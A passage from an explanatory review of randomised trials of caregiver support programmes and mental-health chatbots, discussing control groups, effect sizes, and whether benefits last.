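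*Individualized support for informal caregivers of people with dementia* reports a later trial of the programme, adapted by researchers in Germany, with burden as the main outcome. Over six months, the control group's Zarit burden score rose by 7.0 points, while the programme group's fell by 0.4. A before-and-after comparison of the programme group alone would have missed this benefit. The effect was very large, at about 0.9 SD, but it comes from only 81 people. The two groups barely differed on a short measure of anxiety and depression.

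### The NYU Caregiver Intervention: counselling the whole family

At New York University, Mary Mittelman and her colleagues followed 406 people whose husbands or wives had Alzheimer's disease and lived at home when the study began. *Preserving health of Alzheimer caregivers* (Mittelman, Roth and colleagues, 2007) reports that the trial ran from 1987 to 2006. That is far longer than most trials of support. According to the Family Caregiver Alliance's summary, participants needed at least one close relative in the New York area and could not already be in counselling or a support group.

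Caregivers in the programme group had six counselling sessions in the first four months, two individually and four with relatives they chose. They were then expected to join a weekly support group. They and their families could also phone a counsellor whenever they needed to, for as long as they stayed in the study. Mittelman told Psychiatric News (*Three-Pronged Intervention Eases Caregivers' Depression*) that some people called three or four times a day in a crisis and then not for months, and that others never called but found it comforting that they could.

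This telephone line is the part of the four programmes that most resembles a chatbot, because caregivers decided when and how much to use it. But the counsellors had advanced degrees in social work or a related field, and had often met the family.

The control group also received information, could join support groups, and got advice when they called the centre. They did not get the formal counselling, and their relatives had no contact with the counsellors. Mittelman thought the trial probably understated what the programme would achieve elsewhere, because most caregivers' usual care is worse than what the NYU centre provides.

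The benefit took most of a year to appear. The researchers measured depression every four months in the first year, using the Geriatric Depression Scale, which runs from 0 to 30. At four months, when the counselling sessions had finished, the groups did not clearly differ. Mittelman, Ferris and colleagues (1995) reported in *A comprehensive support program* that the programme group was significantly less depressed than the control group by the eighth month. Over the year, the programme group's depression stayed about the same, while the control group's steadily worsened. By twelve months the groups' scores had moved apart by almost three points, according to Relias Media's *Study confirms support reduces depression*.

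One trial tested counselling and support for people caring for a husband or wife with Alzheimer's disease. After a year, 29.8% of the programme group had symptoms of clinical depression, compared with 45.1% of the control group, according to the National Institute on Aging's *"Enhanced" Counseling, Support Interventions Slash Long-term Risk of Depression among AD Caregivers* (2004). The programme therefore prevented likely depression in about one in every six or seven caregivers. Mittelman, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Sustained Benefit of Supportive Intervention for Depressive Symptoms in Caregivers*, found that the benefit lasted for 3.1 years after people joined and was similar for husbands and wives. The benefit then shrank gradually over the rest of a five-year follow-up.

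Mittelman attributed the delay to the parts of the programme building on one another. A simpler explanation may be that the support groups only started in the fifth month. Another possibility is that counselling mainly stops caregivers from getting more depressed, in which case it couldn't show a benefit until the caregivers without it had got worse. The trial can't separate these explanations, since everyone in the programme group was offered everything in the same order.

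Caregivers' satisfaction, by contrast, improved almost immediately. If the researchers had stopped after four months, they would have reported that caregivers liked the programme but that it had no effect on depression. Most trials of support AI have lasted much less than four months.

The programme also delayed patients' move to a nursing home by an average of 557 days, according to *New York University Caregiver Intervention (NYUCI)*, a review of the trial by the US government's registry of mental health programmes, NREPP. This makes the result on depression more convincing, because the caregivers in the programme group were less depressed even though they went on caring at home for longer.

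It is less clear how long the benefit lasted after the move to a nursing home. The 2004 paper describes it as lasting beyond admission or the patient's death. But *What is the effectiveness of the support worker role*, a systematic review, describes an analysis of the admission period in which the difference in depression lasted only about four months after admission, though burden stayed lower in the programme group. The researchers could study these later effects because they kept measuring caregivers for up to two years after the patient died. *Long-term effects of bereavement and caregiver intervention on dementia caregiver depressive symptoms*, by Haley, Bergman and colleagues, had data from before and after the death for 254 people.

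NREPP's reviewers rated the trial highly and praised its low dropout rate. Their main criticism was that the researchers had analysed the same data many times for successive papers without correcting for the increased risk of false positives. The sample was also 90.9% white. The entry rules matter at least as much for chatbot research, because requiring a relative nearby excluded caregivers with no family to call on, who may be among the most likely to confide in a chatbot.

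A later trial tested the NYU programme with caregivers who differed from the original participants. In *Comparative Effectiveness of 2 Interventions for Hispanic Caregivers of Persons with Dementia*, Luchsinger, Burgio and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 221 Hispanic caregivers in New York, most of them looking after a parent, to six months of the NYU programme or of REACH-OUT, a version of REACH. Burden fell by 4.6 Zarit points with the NYU programme and by 5.2 with REACH-OUT, which was not a significant difference. Depression did not change significantly with either programme.

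The result is hard to interpret because every caregiver received one of the two programmes. Without them, burden might have fallen anyway, or it might have risen as it did in the German control group, in which case both programmes helped by more than the measured change in burden. Stable depression is also ambiguous, because depression stayed stable in the original NYU programme group while it worsened in the control group. Six months is also earlier than the point when the original trial first found a difference.

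### START: eight sessions and six years of follow-up

The NYU programme is hard to offer widely because it needs highly trained counsellors and has no fixed end. START (STrAtegies for RelaTives), a British programme, was designed to be shorter and cheaper. Psychology graduates with no clinical training delivered eight one-to-one sessions from a manual, under a psychologist's supervision. The trial enrolled 260 people who gave at least weekly support to a relative with dementia living at home. Researchers randomly assigned 173 of them to START and 87 to usual care, which included medical treatment, practical help and some support for carers.

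Each session included a relaxation exercise and work on a topic such as difficult behaviour, communication, unhelpful thoughts or how to get help from others. The graduates were trained to help each carer identify a problem and find something that might work, rather than hand out answers. The carer then tried it at home before the next session. In the last session, they wrote a plan for the future based on what had helped. Carers kept the manual and the relaxation recordings. Three-quarters of the START group attended at least five sessions.

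The main outcome was the total score on the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS), which runs from 0 to 42. After two years, the START group scored 2.58 points lower than the usual-care group (confidence interval 0.90 to 4.26), according to 2 Minute Medicine's *START intervention for dementia caregivers linked to reduction of depression symptoms*. Averaged over six years, the difference was 2.00 points (confidence interval 0.63 to 3.38). Anxiety and depression each contributed about half of that difference.

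A gain of 2.00 points is equivalent to a carer answering two of the 14 questions one step more favourably. If HADS totals have an SD of about 7 points, that is a little under 0.3 SD. The START team argued that the gain was large enough for people to notice because it exceeds the scale's minimal clinically important difference. But the threshold they cite comes from *The minimal important difference of the hospital anxiety and depression scale* (Puhan, Frey and colleagues, 2008), which studied 88 patients with severe chronic lung disease. The smallest change that matters to people caring for someone with dementia may be different. The confidence interval also includes effects of well under a point.

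The result for caseness looks much more impressive. The START group's odds of scoring 9 or more on the depression half of the scale were 0.20 times those of the usual-care group (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.52). The START team described this as a fivefold difference in likelihood, but a fivefold difference in odds is a smaller difference in likelihood. If 25% of the usual-care group had likely depression, their odds would be 25 to 75, or 1 to 3. A fifth of that is 1 to 15, so about 6% of the START group would have likely depression, a quarter of the usual-care risk. If half the usual-care group had likely depression, the START figure would be about 17%, a third of the risk. The statistical model also compared carers with the same underlying tendency to depression, and odds ratios from such models usually look more dramatic than the percentages for a whole group.

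Even so, a threefold or fourfold difference in likely depression would be a substantial benefit from eight sessions. It is compatible with the small average gain because a one-point drop, from 9 to 8, can move someone below the cutoff for likely depression. Many carers were also not depressed at the start, so they had little room to improve. The researchers included them deliberately because they hoped to prevent depression as well as relieve it. For anxiety, the odds ratio was 0.50, and the confidence interval just included no effect.

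The six-year figure also needs caution because it mostly reflects the early years. The researchers stopped measuring a carer's mood when the relative died or entered a care home. Half the relatives in the usual-care group had done so within 39 months, and half of those in the START group within 42 months. The later results therefore come from a shrinking group of carers whose relatives were still alive and living at home.

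This loss probably did not create the benefit. Relatives died or moved into care at similar rates in both groups, and when the researchers used a model that allowed for a link between carers' mood and these events, the estimated benefit was 2.01 points. They found no sign that the effect faded, but so few carers were left towards the end that they could have missed some fading. Because they stopped measuring when caring at home ended, START can't show how carers felt during a relative's first months in a care home or in the first year of widowhood.

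### BECCA: the offer of a friend

Many British charities offer befriending, in which a trained volunteer regularly visits someone to talk and keep them company. The BECCA (Befriending and Costs of Caring) trial enrolled 236 people in Norfolk, Suffolk and east London who were caring for a relative with dementia. All lived with the relative or provided at least 20 hours of care a week. A computer assigned 116 to be put in touch with a coordinator who could match them with a volunteer, and 120 to usual care alone.

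Charlesworth, Shepstone and colleagues (2008), in *Does befriending by trained lay workers improve psychological well-being*, describe the volunteers' role as emotional support. Volunteers were meant to make weekly home visits for at least six months. They could listen, chat and sometimes mention a useful service, but the rules barred them from giving advice or doing practical caring tasks. This makes the BECCA trial the closest test in the caregiver literature of a sympathetic companion, although a weekly visitor is not the same as an app available at any hour.

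The same team's *Befriending carers of people with dementia* (British Medical Journal, 2008) reported no benefit on the main outcome, depression on the HADS after 15 months, in an intention-to-treat analysis. It found no benefit on any secondary outcome either, including anxiety and loneliness, though loneliness is what a befriender might most be expected to improve.

However, most carers who were offered befriending never had much of it. Of the 116, 60 (52%) accepted a match and only 37 (32%) had a befriender for six months or more. Those 37 had depression scores about 1.4 points better than the control group's, with a confidence interval from 0.09 points worse to 2.84 points better. This doesn't establish that befriending works for people who stick with it, because the interval includes no difference and the 37 were not a random subset of the carers offered it.

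The comparison does not show that befriending lowered depression, because the 37 befriended carers selected themselves. Suppose that befriending has no effect, and that 32% of carers are coping fairly well and average 7 on the depression scale, while the rest average 8.5. Both randomised groups then average about 8. If the carers who are coping are also the ones with enough energy for a weekly visitor, the befriended carers average 7 and the control group 8, so befriending seems to have lowered depression by a point.

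Selection could also have made the comparison understate the benefit, if the loneliest carers kept their befrienders longest. We can't tell from these figures which way selection worked, though statisticians have less biased ways of estimating the effect on people who take up an offer. The result also comes from a small subgroup, and it wasn't statistically significant even before allowing for selection.

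BECCA also doesn't prove that befriending is useless, because the trial could easily have missed a benefit to the people who had visits. If six months of visits lowered depression by 1.4 points, but only for the 32% who had them, the average for everyone offered a befriender would improve by less than half a point. With about 95 people in each group and a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error would be more than a point either way. BECCA does show that a health service would get little for its money by paying for the offer of a befriender. Charlesworth and colleagues advised against commissioning befriending schemes on their own.

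The researchers found weak evidence that befriending might be better value for money if its effects on the person with dementia were also counted. They didn't interview the people with dementia, so this finding relies on the carers' views of them.

### Skills, family or company?

The four trials suggest that skills training, problem-solving and family counselling work better than company, but they can't establish this on their own because they differ in much besides content, including how many caregivers took up the support. Among caregivers assigned to REACH II, 83% had at least five of the nine home visits, and 75% of START's carers attended at least five of eight sessions. BECCA's result might have been better if its volunteers had reached as many people.

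Studies that gave people the same amount of attention but different content offer a fairer test. Charlesworth and colleagues cite a trial in which people with schizophrenia that had not responded to treatment received either befriending or cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured therapy for changing unhelpful thoughts and habits. Both groups did equally well at first, but nine months later the therapy group was doing better. One explanation is that people can keep using the skills they learn in therapy, whereas a friendly conversation helps only while it lasts. Schizophrenia is very different from caregiving, but if companion chatbots follow the same pattern, short trials could overstate their lasting benefit.

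The content of the support also mattered among caregivers in Hong Kong. *Long-Term Outcomes of the Benefit-Finding Group Intervention for Alzheimer's Family Caregivers* (Cheng, 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned 96 caregivers to practise finding positive meaning in caregiving or to take one of two dementia education courses. All had four three-hour sessions at home. At the four-month follow-up, those who had practised finding meaning were 0.75 to 0.85 SD less depressed than those who had taken the courses, but the effect later diminished.

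There is some evidence that involving the family helps caregivers, but it is limited. Four of the six NYU counselling sessions included relatives, and caregivers became more satisfied with the support they had from family and friends. In REACH I, the one programme that reduced depression included family therapy. But the NYU caregivers also had individual counselling, a support group and a telephone line, so we can't tell from the trial which of these helped. The NYU programme did no better than REACH-OUT when Luchsinger and colleagues compared them directly.

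These findings suggest that whether a chatbot helps caregivers depends on the kind of support it gives. A chatbot that listens and sympathises every night is more like BECCA's volunteers, while one that helps a caregiver choose a problem, try something and report back the following week is more like START. The same model can do either, depending on its instructions and what the user asks for, so a trial that records only whether people had access to it would mix two quite different kinds of support.

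### How typical are these results?

Famous trials tend to be successful ones, so reviews of many trials are a useful check. *Interventions to Relieve the Burden on Informal Caregivers of Older People* covers 26 studies of support for dementia caregivers. In 21 of them, burden, depression or both improved more than with standard care. In four, the programme had no advantage. In one of those four, caregivers' burden, depression and quality of life all improved, but they improved just as much with usual care.

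The count probably overstates how often the programmes succeed, because a tiny benefit in a weak study counts as much as a large one in a strong study, and researchers are more likely to publish trials that worked. Charlesworth and colleagues reviewed earlier reviews and found broad agreement that much of the research on caregiver support was of doubtful quality. The programmes with the greatest effects were generally comprehensive and intensive. START's designers drew a similar lesson and aimed for several components, delivered one to one over at least six sessions.

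Helping the person with dementia does not seem to be enough to improve the caregiver's mood. *Effectiveness, acceptability, and completeness of intervention reporting of psychological interventions* is a meta-analysis of psychological programmes for people with dementia or milder memory problems. Five of the trials, with 736 participants, also measured depression in caregivers. The pooled effect was close to zero (0.01 SD), with a confidence interval from 0.27 SD in one direction to 0.30 SD in the other. Results varied so much between trials that the predicted effect in a new trial ranged from almost 1 SD better to almost 1 SD worse, so some of these programmes could help caregivers and others could harm them.

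A recent trial, *The MOMANT study, a caregiver support programme with activities at home*, also found no effect on caregivers' depression. After three months, caregivers in the programme reported more positive experiences of caring than the control group, but the difference had gone by six months.

The timing of these effects varies too much for a single measurement to catch them all. Researchers measuring only at four months would have missed the NYU programme's effect on depression, which appeared later, and found a large effect in Hong Kong that soon shrank.

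## Does support AI help more than the alternatives?

A trial can show only whether something works better than what its control group received. Befriending, for example, was the support being tested in BECCA, but it was the control for a structured therapy in the schizophrenia trial. In a chatbot trial, the control group might be put on a waiting list or given ordinary care, a diary, a different chatbot, a fellow student to text or a therapist. The same chatbot can do well against one of these and badly against another.

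### A waiting list

People on a waiting list get the chatbot once the trial is over, which makes recruitment easier. Like any control group, a waiting list also lets researchers account for people who would soon have felt better anyway.

A waitlist comparison does not control for the expectation of benefit, as *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* points out. Waiting can also change what people do. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* warns that symptoms may persist while people look forward to treatment. A caregiver who expects a chatbot in eight weeks may put off ringing the memory clinic until then.

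*Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* summarises a review by Mohr and colleagues, which suggests that the choice of comparison group matters a great deal. Psychological treatments for depression looked most effective against a waiting list or usual care, less effective against no treatment or a placebo, and least effective against an active control. The difference between waiting lists and no treatment suggests that waiting for help is not the same as having none, though the trials may have differed in other ways too.

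The best-known trial of support AI compared it with a waiting list. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to deliver therapy. Through advertisements on Meta's platforms, the researchers recruited 210 American adults who had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to the waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, then stayed available without prompts for another four. Users spent an average of about six hours with it.

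*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, National Elf Service's commentary on the trial, reports that scores on the PHQ-9 depression scale fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list after four weeks, and by 7.93 and 4.22 after eight. The eight-week gap of 3.7 points is about 0.6 times the standard deviation (SD) of people's changes. It also equals the average change that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues found people needed before they were likely to feel better, though severely depressed people needed more. At four weeks, Therabot users had also improved more than the waiting list on anxiety (by 0.84 SD, confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and worries about weight (by 0.82 SD, 0.26 to 1.37), which are large effects. Very few people dropped out.

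Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gave more prominence to a different number, a 51% average fall in depression symptoms among Therabot users. That figure compares users only with their own earlier scores. Over eight weeks, people on the waiting list improved more than half as much as Therabot users, so Therabot caused less than half of its users' improvement.

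Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author of the trial by Heinz and colleagues, said that the results were comparable to those of the best outpatient therapy. The trial can't establish that, because the researchers did not assign anyone to a therapist. Heinz and colleagues recommend further trials with an active control and with in-person therapy of similar length.

Therabot's users also had human supervision, unlike people who confide in ChatGPT at home. Staff checked its replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct a reply, for example when Therabot gave medical advice. The researchers also have a stake in the product. Jacobson's lab has worked on Therabot since 2019, and he and Michael Heinz, the first author, co-founded a company to bring it into use, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for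 Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

The Flourish trial tested lighter support on people who were not seeking treatment. Flourish is an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks with them and suggests an activity, such as going for a walk or paying someone a compliment. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *AI for Proactive Mental Health*) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US colleges and universities to the app or a waiting list for six weeks. They asked the app group to use it at least two days a week, and 43% did so throughout.

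By the sixth week, the app group reported 0.33 SD more positive emotion than the control group. Over the six weeks, its scores also changed more favorably on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a broad measure of psychological wellbeing. The researchers found no clear effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress, possibly because most of the students had few symptoms to begin with.

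Even the positive results are fragile. The researchers tested 12 outcomes, and the six that improved had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the app had no effect. Chance would rarely produce six such results in 12 independent tests, but these outcomes overlap, because a student in a good mood will probably answer all the questionnaires more positively. None of the six would pass the strictest common correction for multiple tests, which here requires a p-value below about 0.004.

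Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third author advises it and owns shares. The other three, who recruited the students and collected the data, declared no conflicts of interest. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they had no active control, so they can't rule out that students benefited from taking part in something supportive, or gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

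These two trials are among the more favourable results in a very mixed literature. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials and found an average benefit of 0.30 SD on problems such as depression and anxiety. The confidence interval ran from almost zero to 0.59 SD. The likely effect in a new trial ranged from 0.85 SD worse to 1.67 SD better, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular chatbot's effect. The review excluded trials in which the control group also used a chatbot.

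### Usual care

When usual care is the control, people in both groups keep whatever help they would normally get. A health service needs this comparison when deciding whether to add a chatbot to what it already offers. The comparison doesn't show which part of the new support helped, or whether any extra attention would have done as well. The result also depends on how good usual care is, as Mittelman noted about the NYU trial.

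For many people, usual care now includes ChatGPT. A trial that compares a new support app with usual care may therefore partly compare one AI with another, and could find no benefit even if both helped. Researchers can forbid the control group from using chatbots, but then the comparison no longer reflects how people ordinarily live.

### An equally engaging activity

Some researchers give the control group something else to do for the same number of days, such as writing a diary or, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), playing word games. This controls for the effects of a daily routine, regular contact with researchers and the feeling of doing something about a problem. It controls for expectations only if people think the activity might help them, and few people expect word games to make them less lonely.

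These general influences can be large. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* also describes a meta-analysis of supportive talking therapy in which Cuijpers and colleagues attributed nearly a third of the improvement in depression to spontaneous recovery and nearly half to factors that different therapies share. A waiting-list control group accounts for spontaneous recovery but not for the shared factors.

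Suppose 600 caregivers join a trial of a chatbot. A computer puts 200 on a waiting list, asks 200 to write about their day each evening, and gives 200 the chatbot. The PHQ-9 scores have an SD of 5 points:

| Group | Average at start | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Diary | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| Chatbot | 12.0 | 9.0 |

The chatbot is better than the waiting list by 2 points, or 0.4 SD, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 3.0. It is better than the diary by 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.8 points worse to 1.2 better. A company that ran only the first comparison could truthfully say that its chatbot relieves depression, and a sceptic who ran only the second could truthfully say that it does no better than a diary. In this invented case, caregivers benefit from putting the day into words, and the chatbot's replies add little or nothing.

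Even so, the chatbot might be the better option to offer. Caregivers may write in a diary every evening while a research team is reminding them, then stop when the trial ends. If they keep talking to the chatbot, it could help more people over a year than a diary that works equally well but goes unused.

### Another AI

A trial that compares a specially designed chatbot with an ordinary one can show whether the design adds any benefit, but not whether either chatbot is better than none. The four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab has the same limit, because it compared different ways of using ChatGPT with each other. Researchers can address this by adding a group with no chatbot.

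*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots with no chatbot among 147 adults over three weeks. One group used ChatMind, an AI therapy app that guides users towards a small step they could take, and another talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no chatbot. Both differences were smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues regard as clinically important, and neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety or wellbeing.

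ChatMind and ChatGPT did not clearly differ, but the trial was too small to show that they work equally well. On the PHQ-9, the confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.46 SD in ChatMind's favour to 0.39 SD in ChatGPT's. More than a third of participants didn't complete the final survey. The researchers also recruited some participants through another app owned by ChatMind's parent company, so the sample may have been unusually keen on this kind of help.

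Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, found a similar pattern among university students. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 SD and anxiety by 0.44 SD compared with waiting lists and other minimal controls. Only two of the trials they could pool used another chatbot as the control. Both compared MYLO, a scripted program that helps people work through a problem, with ELIZA, a later version of the 1960s program that turns users' statements into questions, and MYLO did no better. This result is consistent with the idea that people benefit from describing their troubles regardless of how the program replies, but the estimates are very imprecise and neither program resembles a modern language model.

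### A human peer

Comparing a chatbot with an untrained person tests whether people gain as much from AI company as from human company. Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk, Abhay Singh, Lyle Ungar and Elizabeth Dunn made this comparison in a trial published in 2026 in the Journal of Experimental Social Psychology. They randomly assigned each of 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another, randomly chosen first-year student. Others texted Sam, a chatbot that the researchers had designed to be a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence about their day.

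Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the groups that talked to a chatbot or wrote a sentence, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students had less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing their sentence. A trial that measured only mood right after each conversation would have found this short-term benefit but missed whether students became less lonely.

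Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a newer chatbot might do better. But poor replies don't seem to explain the result, because Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. Students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li's explanation is that people also need the chance to care for someone else. A fellow student can also offer practical things, such as an invitation to a study group, and a third of the students with a human partner exchanged contact details at the end. The trial can't show which of these mattered.

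Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before texting. Some of the benefit could have come from that meeting. Most of the students also weren't very lonely at the start, and a campus gives them plenty of people to meet. Dunn suggested that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people such as elderly adults. A 70-year-old who can't leave her husband alone has fewer chances to turn a texting partner into a friend, but she might also value the contact more.

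The chatbot did no better than a diary on loneliness, but students were somewhat more likely to keep using it after the trial. Students with a human partner were the most likely to keep up their routine.

### A trained professional

A comparison with a therapist or counsellor can show whether AI could stand in for professional help. It is only informative if the professional help works, and researchers can check this by including a group that gets neither. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to Kai, an AI chatbot that draws on several kinds of therapy, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. They ran the trial in collaboration with Kai's makers. These are the average changes after 12 weeks:

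| Scale | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −0.9 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.9 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5) | +6.5 | +0.7 | −2.6 |

Lower scores are better for anxiety and depression, and higher scores are better for wellbeing. Kai beat group therapy by about 2 points on anxiety, but group therapy wasn't helping with anxiety, which rose just as much there as on the waiting list. Readers could not have known this without the waiting list. The headline of ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* is true of depression, for which group therapy did help and Kai's extra advantage was too small to be clear.

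Group therapy also differs from private sessions with a therapist. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing*, lists a second experiment that compares Kai with individual therapy.

### When "nothing" is the right comparison

Many people who use support AI have no therapist and nobody they could text at two in the morning, so it doesn't help them to learn that a good therapist would have been better than a chatbot. Jacobson reports that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, and that Therabot's users often turned to it in the middle of the night. Kuta and colleagues cite an estimate that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get even minimally adequate treatment.

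A control group with no support can be the fairest comparison. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* notes that such a control may suit people who usually get no care, and that a waiting list can be realistic where long waits are normal, as in the British National Health Service. A no-support control is right when the people in the trial would otherwise have had no help and the decision-maker can only offer the chatbot or change nothing. If no other help is coming, researchers should also tell the control group so, since caregivers may behave differently if they think they are on a waiting list.

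Comparing a support chatbot with no support at all is harder to defend over a whole year. If the chatbot makes a caregiver less likely to ring her sister on Sundays, her alternative to the chatbot included the support she got from those calls.

The argument that people have nobody to talk to is also weak when an organisation could easily provide a human alternative. Li and colleagues needed little more than a free messaging app and a list of willing students to provide one. A university choosing between buying a chatbot and pairing up its new students can't use this argument to justify testing the chatbot only against a waiting list.

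Researchers can check whether a control group really went without support by asking its members what they did the last time they felt low at night. If most of them talked to ChatGPT, the trial has compared the new app with ChatGPT rather than with no support.

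## Do the benefits last?

The chatbot trials described so far followed people for two to 12 weeks. A caregiver may look after her husband for ten years, so she needs to know whether a benefit seen at eight weeks will persist years later. But "lasting" can mean several things, and a trial that tests one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

### Three kinds of lasting benefit

A benefit may continue as long as someone uses the chatbot, remain after she stops, or appear only after months. Suppose researchers give half of a group of caregivers a chatbot for six months, then end their access and keep measuring everyone's depression for another six. This table shows how many points lower the chatbot group would score on the PHQ-9 than the control group in each case. The numbers are invented. The last row shows a benefit that doesn't last in any of these senses.

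| Pattern | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months (access ends) | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only during use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Outlasts use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Appears late | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wears off despite use | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the researchers measured only at one month, the late benefit would look like no benefit and the other three patterns would look identical. If they measured only at six months, they couldn't tell a benefit that needs continued use from one that outlasts it. If they measured only at 12 months, they couldn't tell a late benefit from one that had been there all along. To tell all four patterns apart, they need to measure soon after the start, just before access ends and several months after that.

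Caregiver trials have produced two of these patterns. START's carers were still less depressed years after their eight sessions, while the NYU programme's effect on depression became clear only in the eighth month. A chatbot that mainly keeps people company may be more likely to help only while they use it. That isn't necessarily a defect, but it means a caregiver could lose the benefit if the app shuts down.

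In ordinary life, people choose when to stop using a chatbot, so comparing those who stop with those who continue doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

The gap between the groups can also close because the control group catches up. Suppose a student recovers from exam stress in March with a chatbot, but would have recovered in June without it. The chatbot has given her three better months, but a trial that measured students only in July would find no benefit.

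### What 32 older trials found

*Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 32 randomised trials with 6,089 participants. Half the trials tested chatbots, and the rest animated characters, virtual reality programs or avatars. The researchers last searched for trials in May 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the review covers none of today's chatbots.

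When the programmes ended, depression and general anxiety were both 0.29 SD lower than in the control groups. At follow-up, the benefit was 0.16 SD for depression (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.26) and 0.08 SD for anxiety (−0.04 to 0.20, where a negative value means worse than control). Quan and colleagues cite the review as finding no significant long-term effects on either, which is right for anxiety and most of the other outcomes but wrong for depression. The lasting effect on depression was small. If PHQ-9 scores have an SD of 5 points, 0.16 SD is less than one point.

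The anxiety result doesn't prove that the benefit disappeared, because its interval includes both zero and 0.16 SD, the estimate for depression. So the review doesn't show that chatbots have a lasting effect on depression but not on anxiety. He and colleagues' correction for studies that may have gone unpublished strengthens the case against a lasting effect on anxiety. It gave an estimate of 0.00 SD, with an interval from 0.11 SD worse to 0.11 SD better.

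These estimates also rest on few trials. Of the 32 trials, 17 had no follow-up, seven followed people for up to eight weeks, and eight followed them for nine weeks or more. The 22 comparisons behind the depression estimate must therefore come from at most 15 trials, with some counted more than once. Five of the 32 trials lasted a day or less, according to *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews.

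The effect on depression was smaller in studies with at least 17 weeks of follow-up than in those with less. The benefit may fade over time, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049) and the studies also differed in other ways. He and colleagues counted every follow-up result as long-term, whether or not people could still use the program, so their estimate doesn't show whether the benefit lasts after people stop using it.

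Newer trials have not settled whether the benefits last. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, a more recent meta-analysis, found a larger immediate benefit for depression, 0.55 SD across 27 trials. But it rated the certainty of the evidence as low for long-term depression and very low for long-term anxiety.

### From one conversation to two weeks of use

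A much larger study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a single conversation with a general-purpose chatbot has any effect a few weeks later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran the study with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The control group talked to the same model about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

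By follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. The advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group just after the conversation and 0.02 lower at follow-up, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Scores of this kind usually have an SD of about 1, so the follow-up result rules out all but a very small average difference. The average also did not hide a group harmed by the advice, since about 6% to 8% of people got clearly worse on short depression and anxiety scales whatever they had talked about.

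This comes close to ruling out an effect of discussing a problem with an AI rather than discussing hobbies with one. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The hobby chatbot gave advice as well, and 59.5% of its users said they had followed it. Three weeks may also be too short. Someone who took the model's advice to change jobs might still be applying by then, and would find out only months later whether the move was a good idea.

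People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who are ready to change something in their lives may follow advice and also feel better for other reasons.

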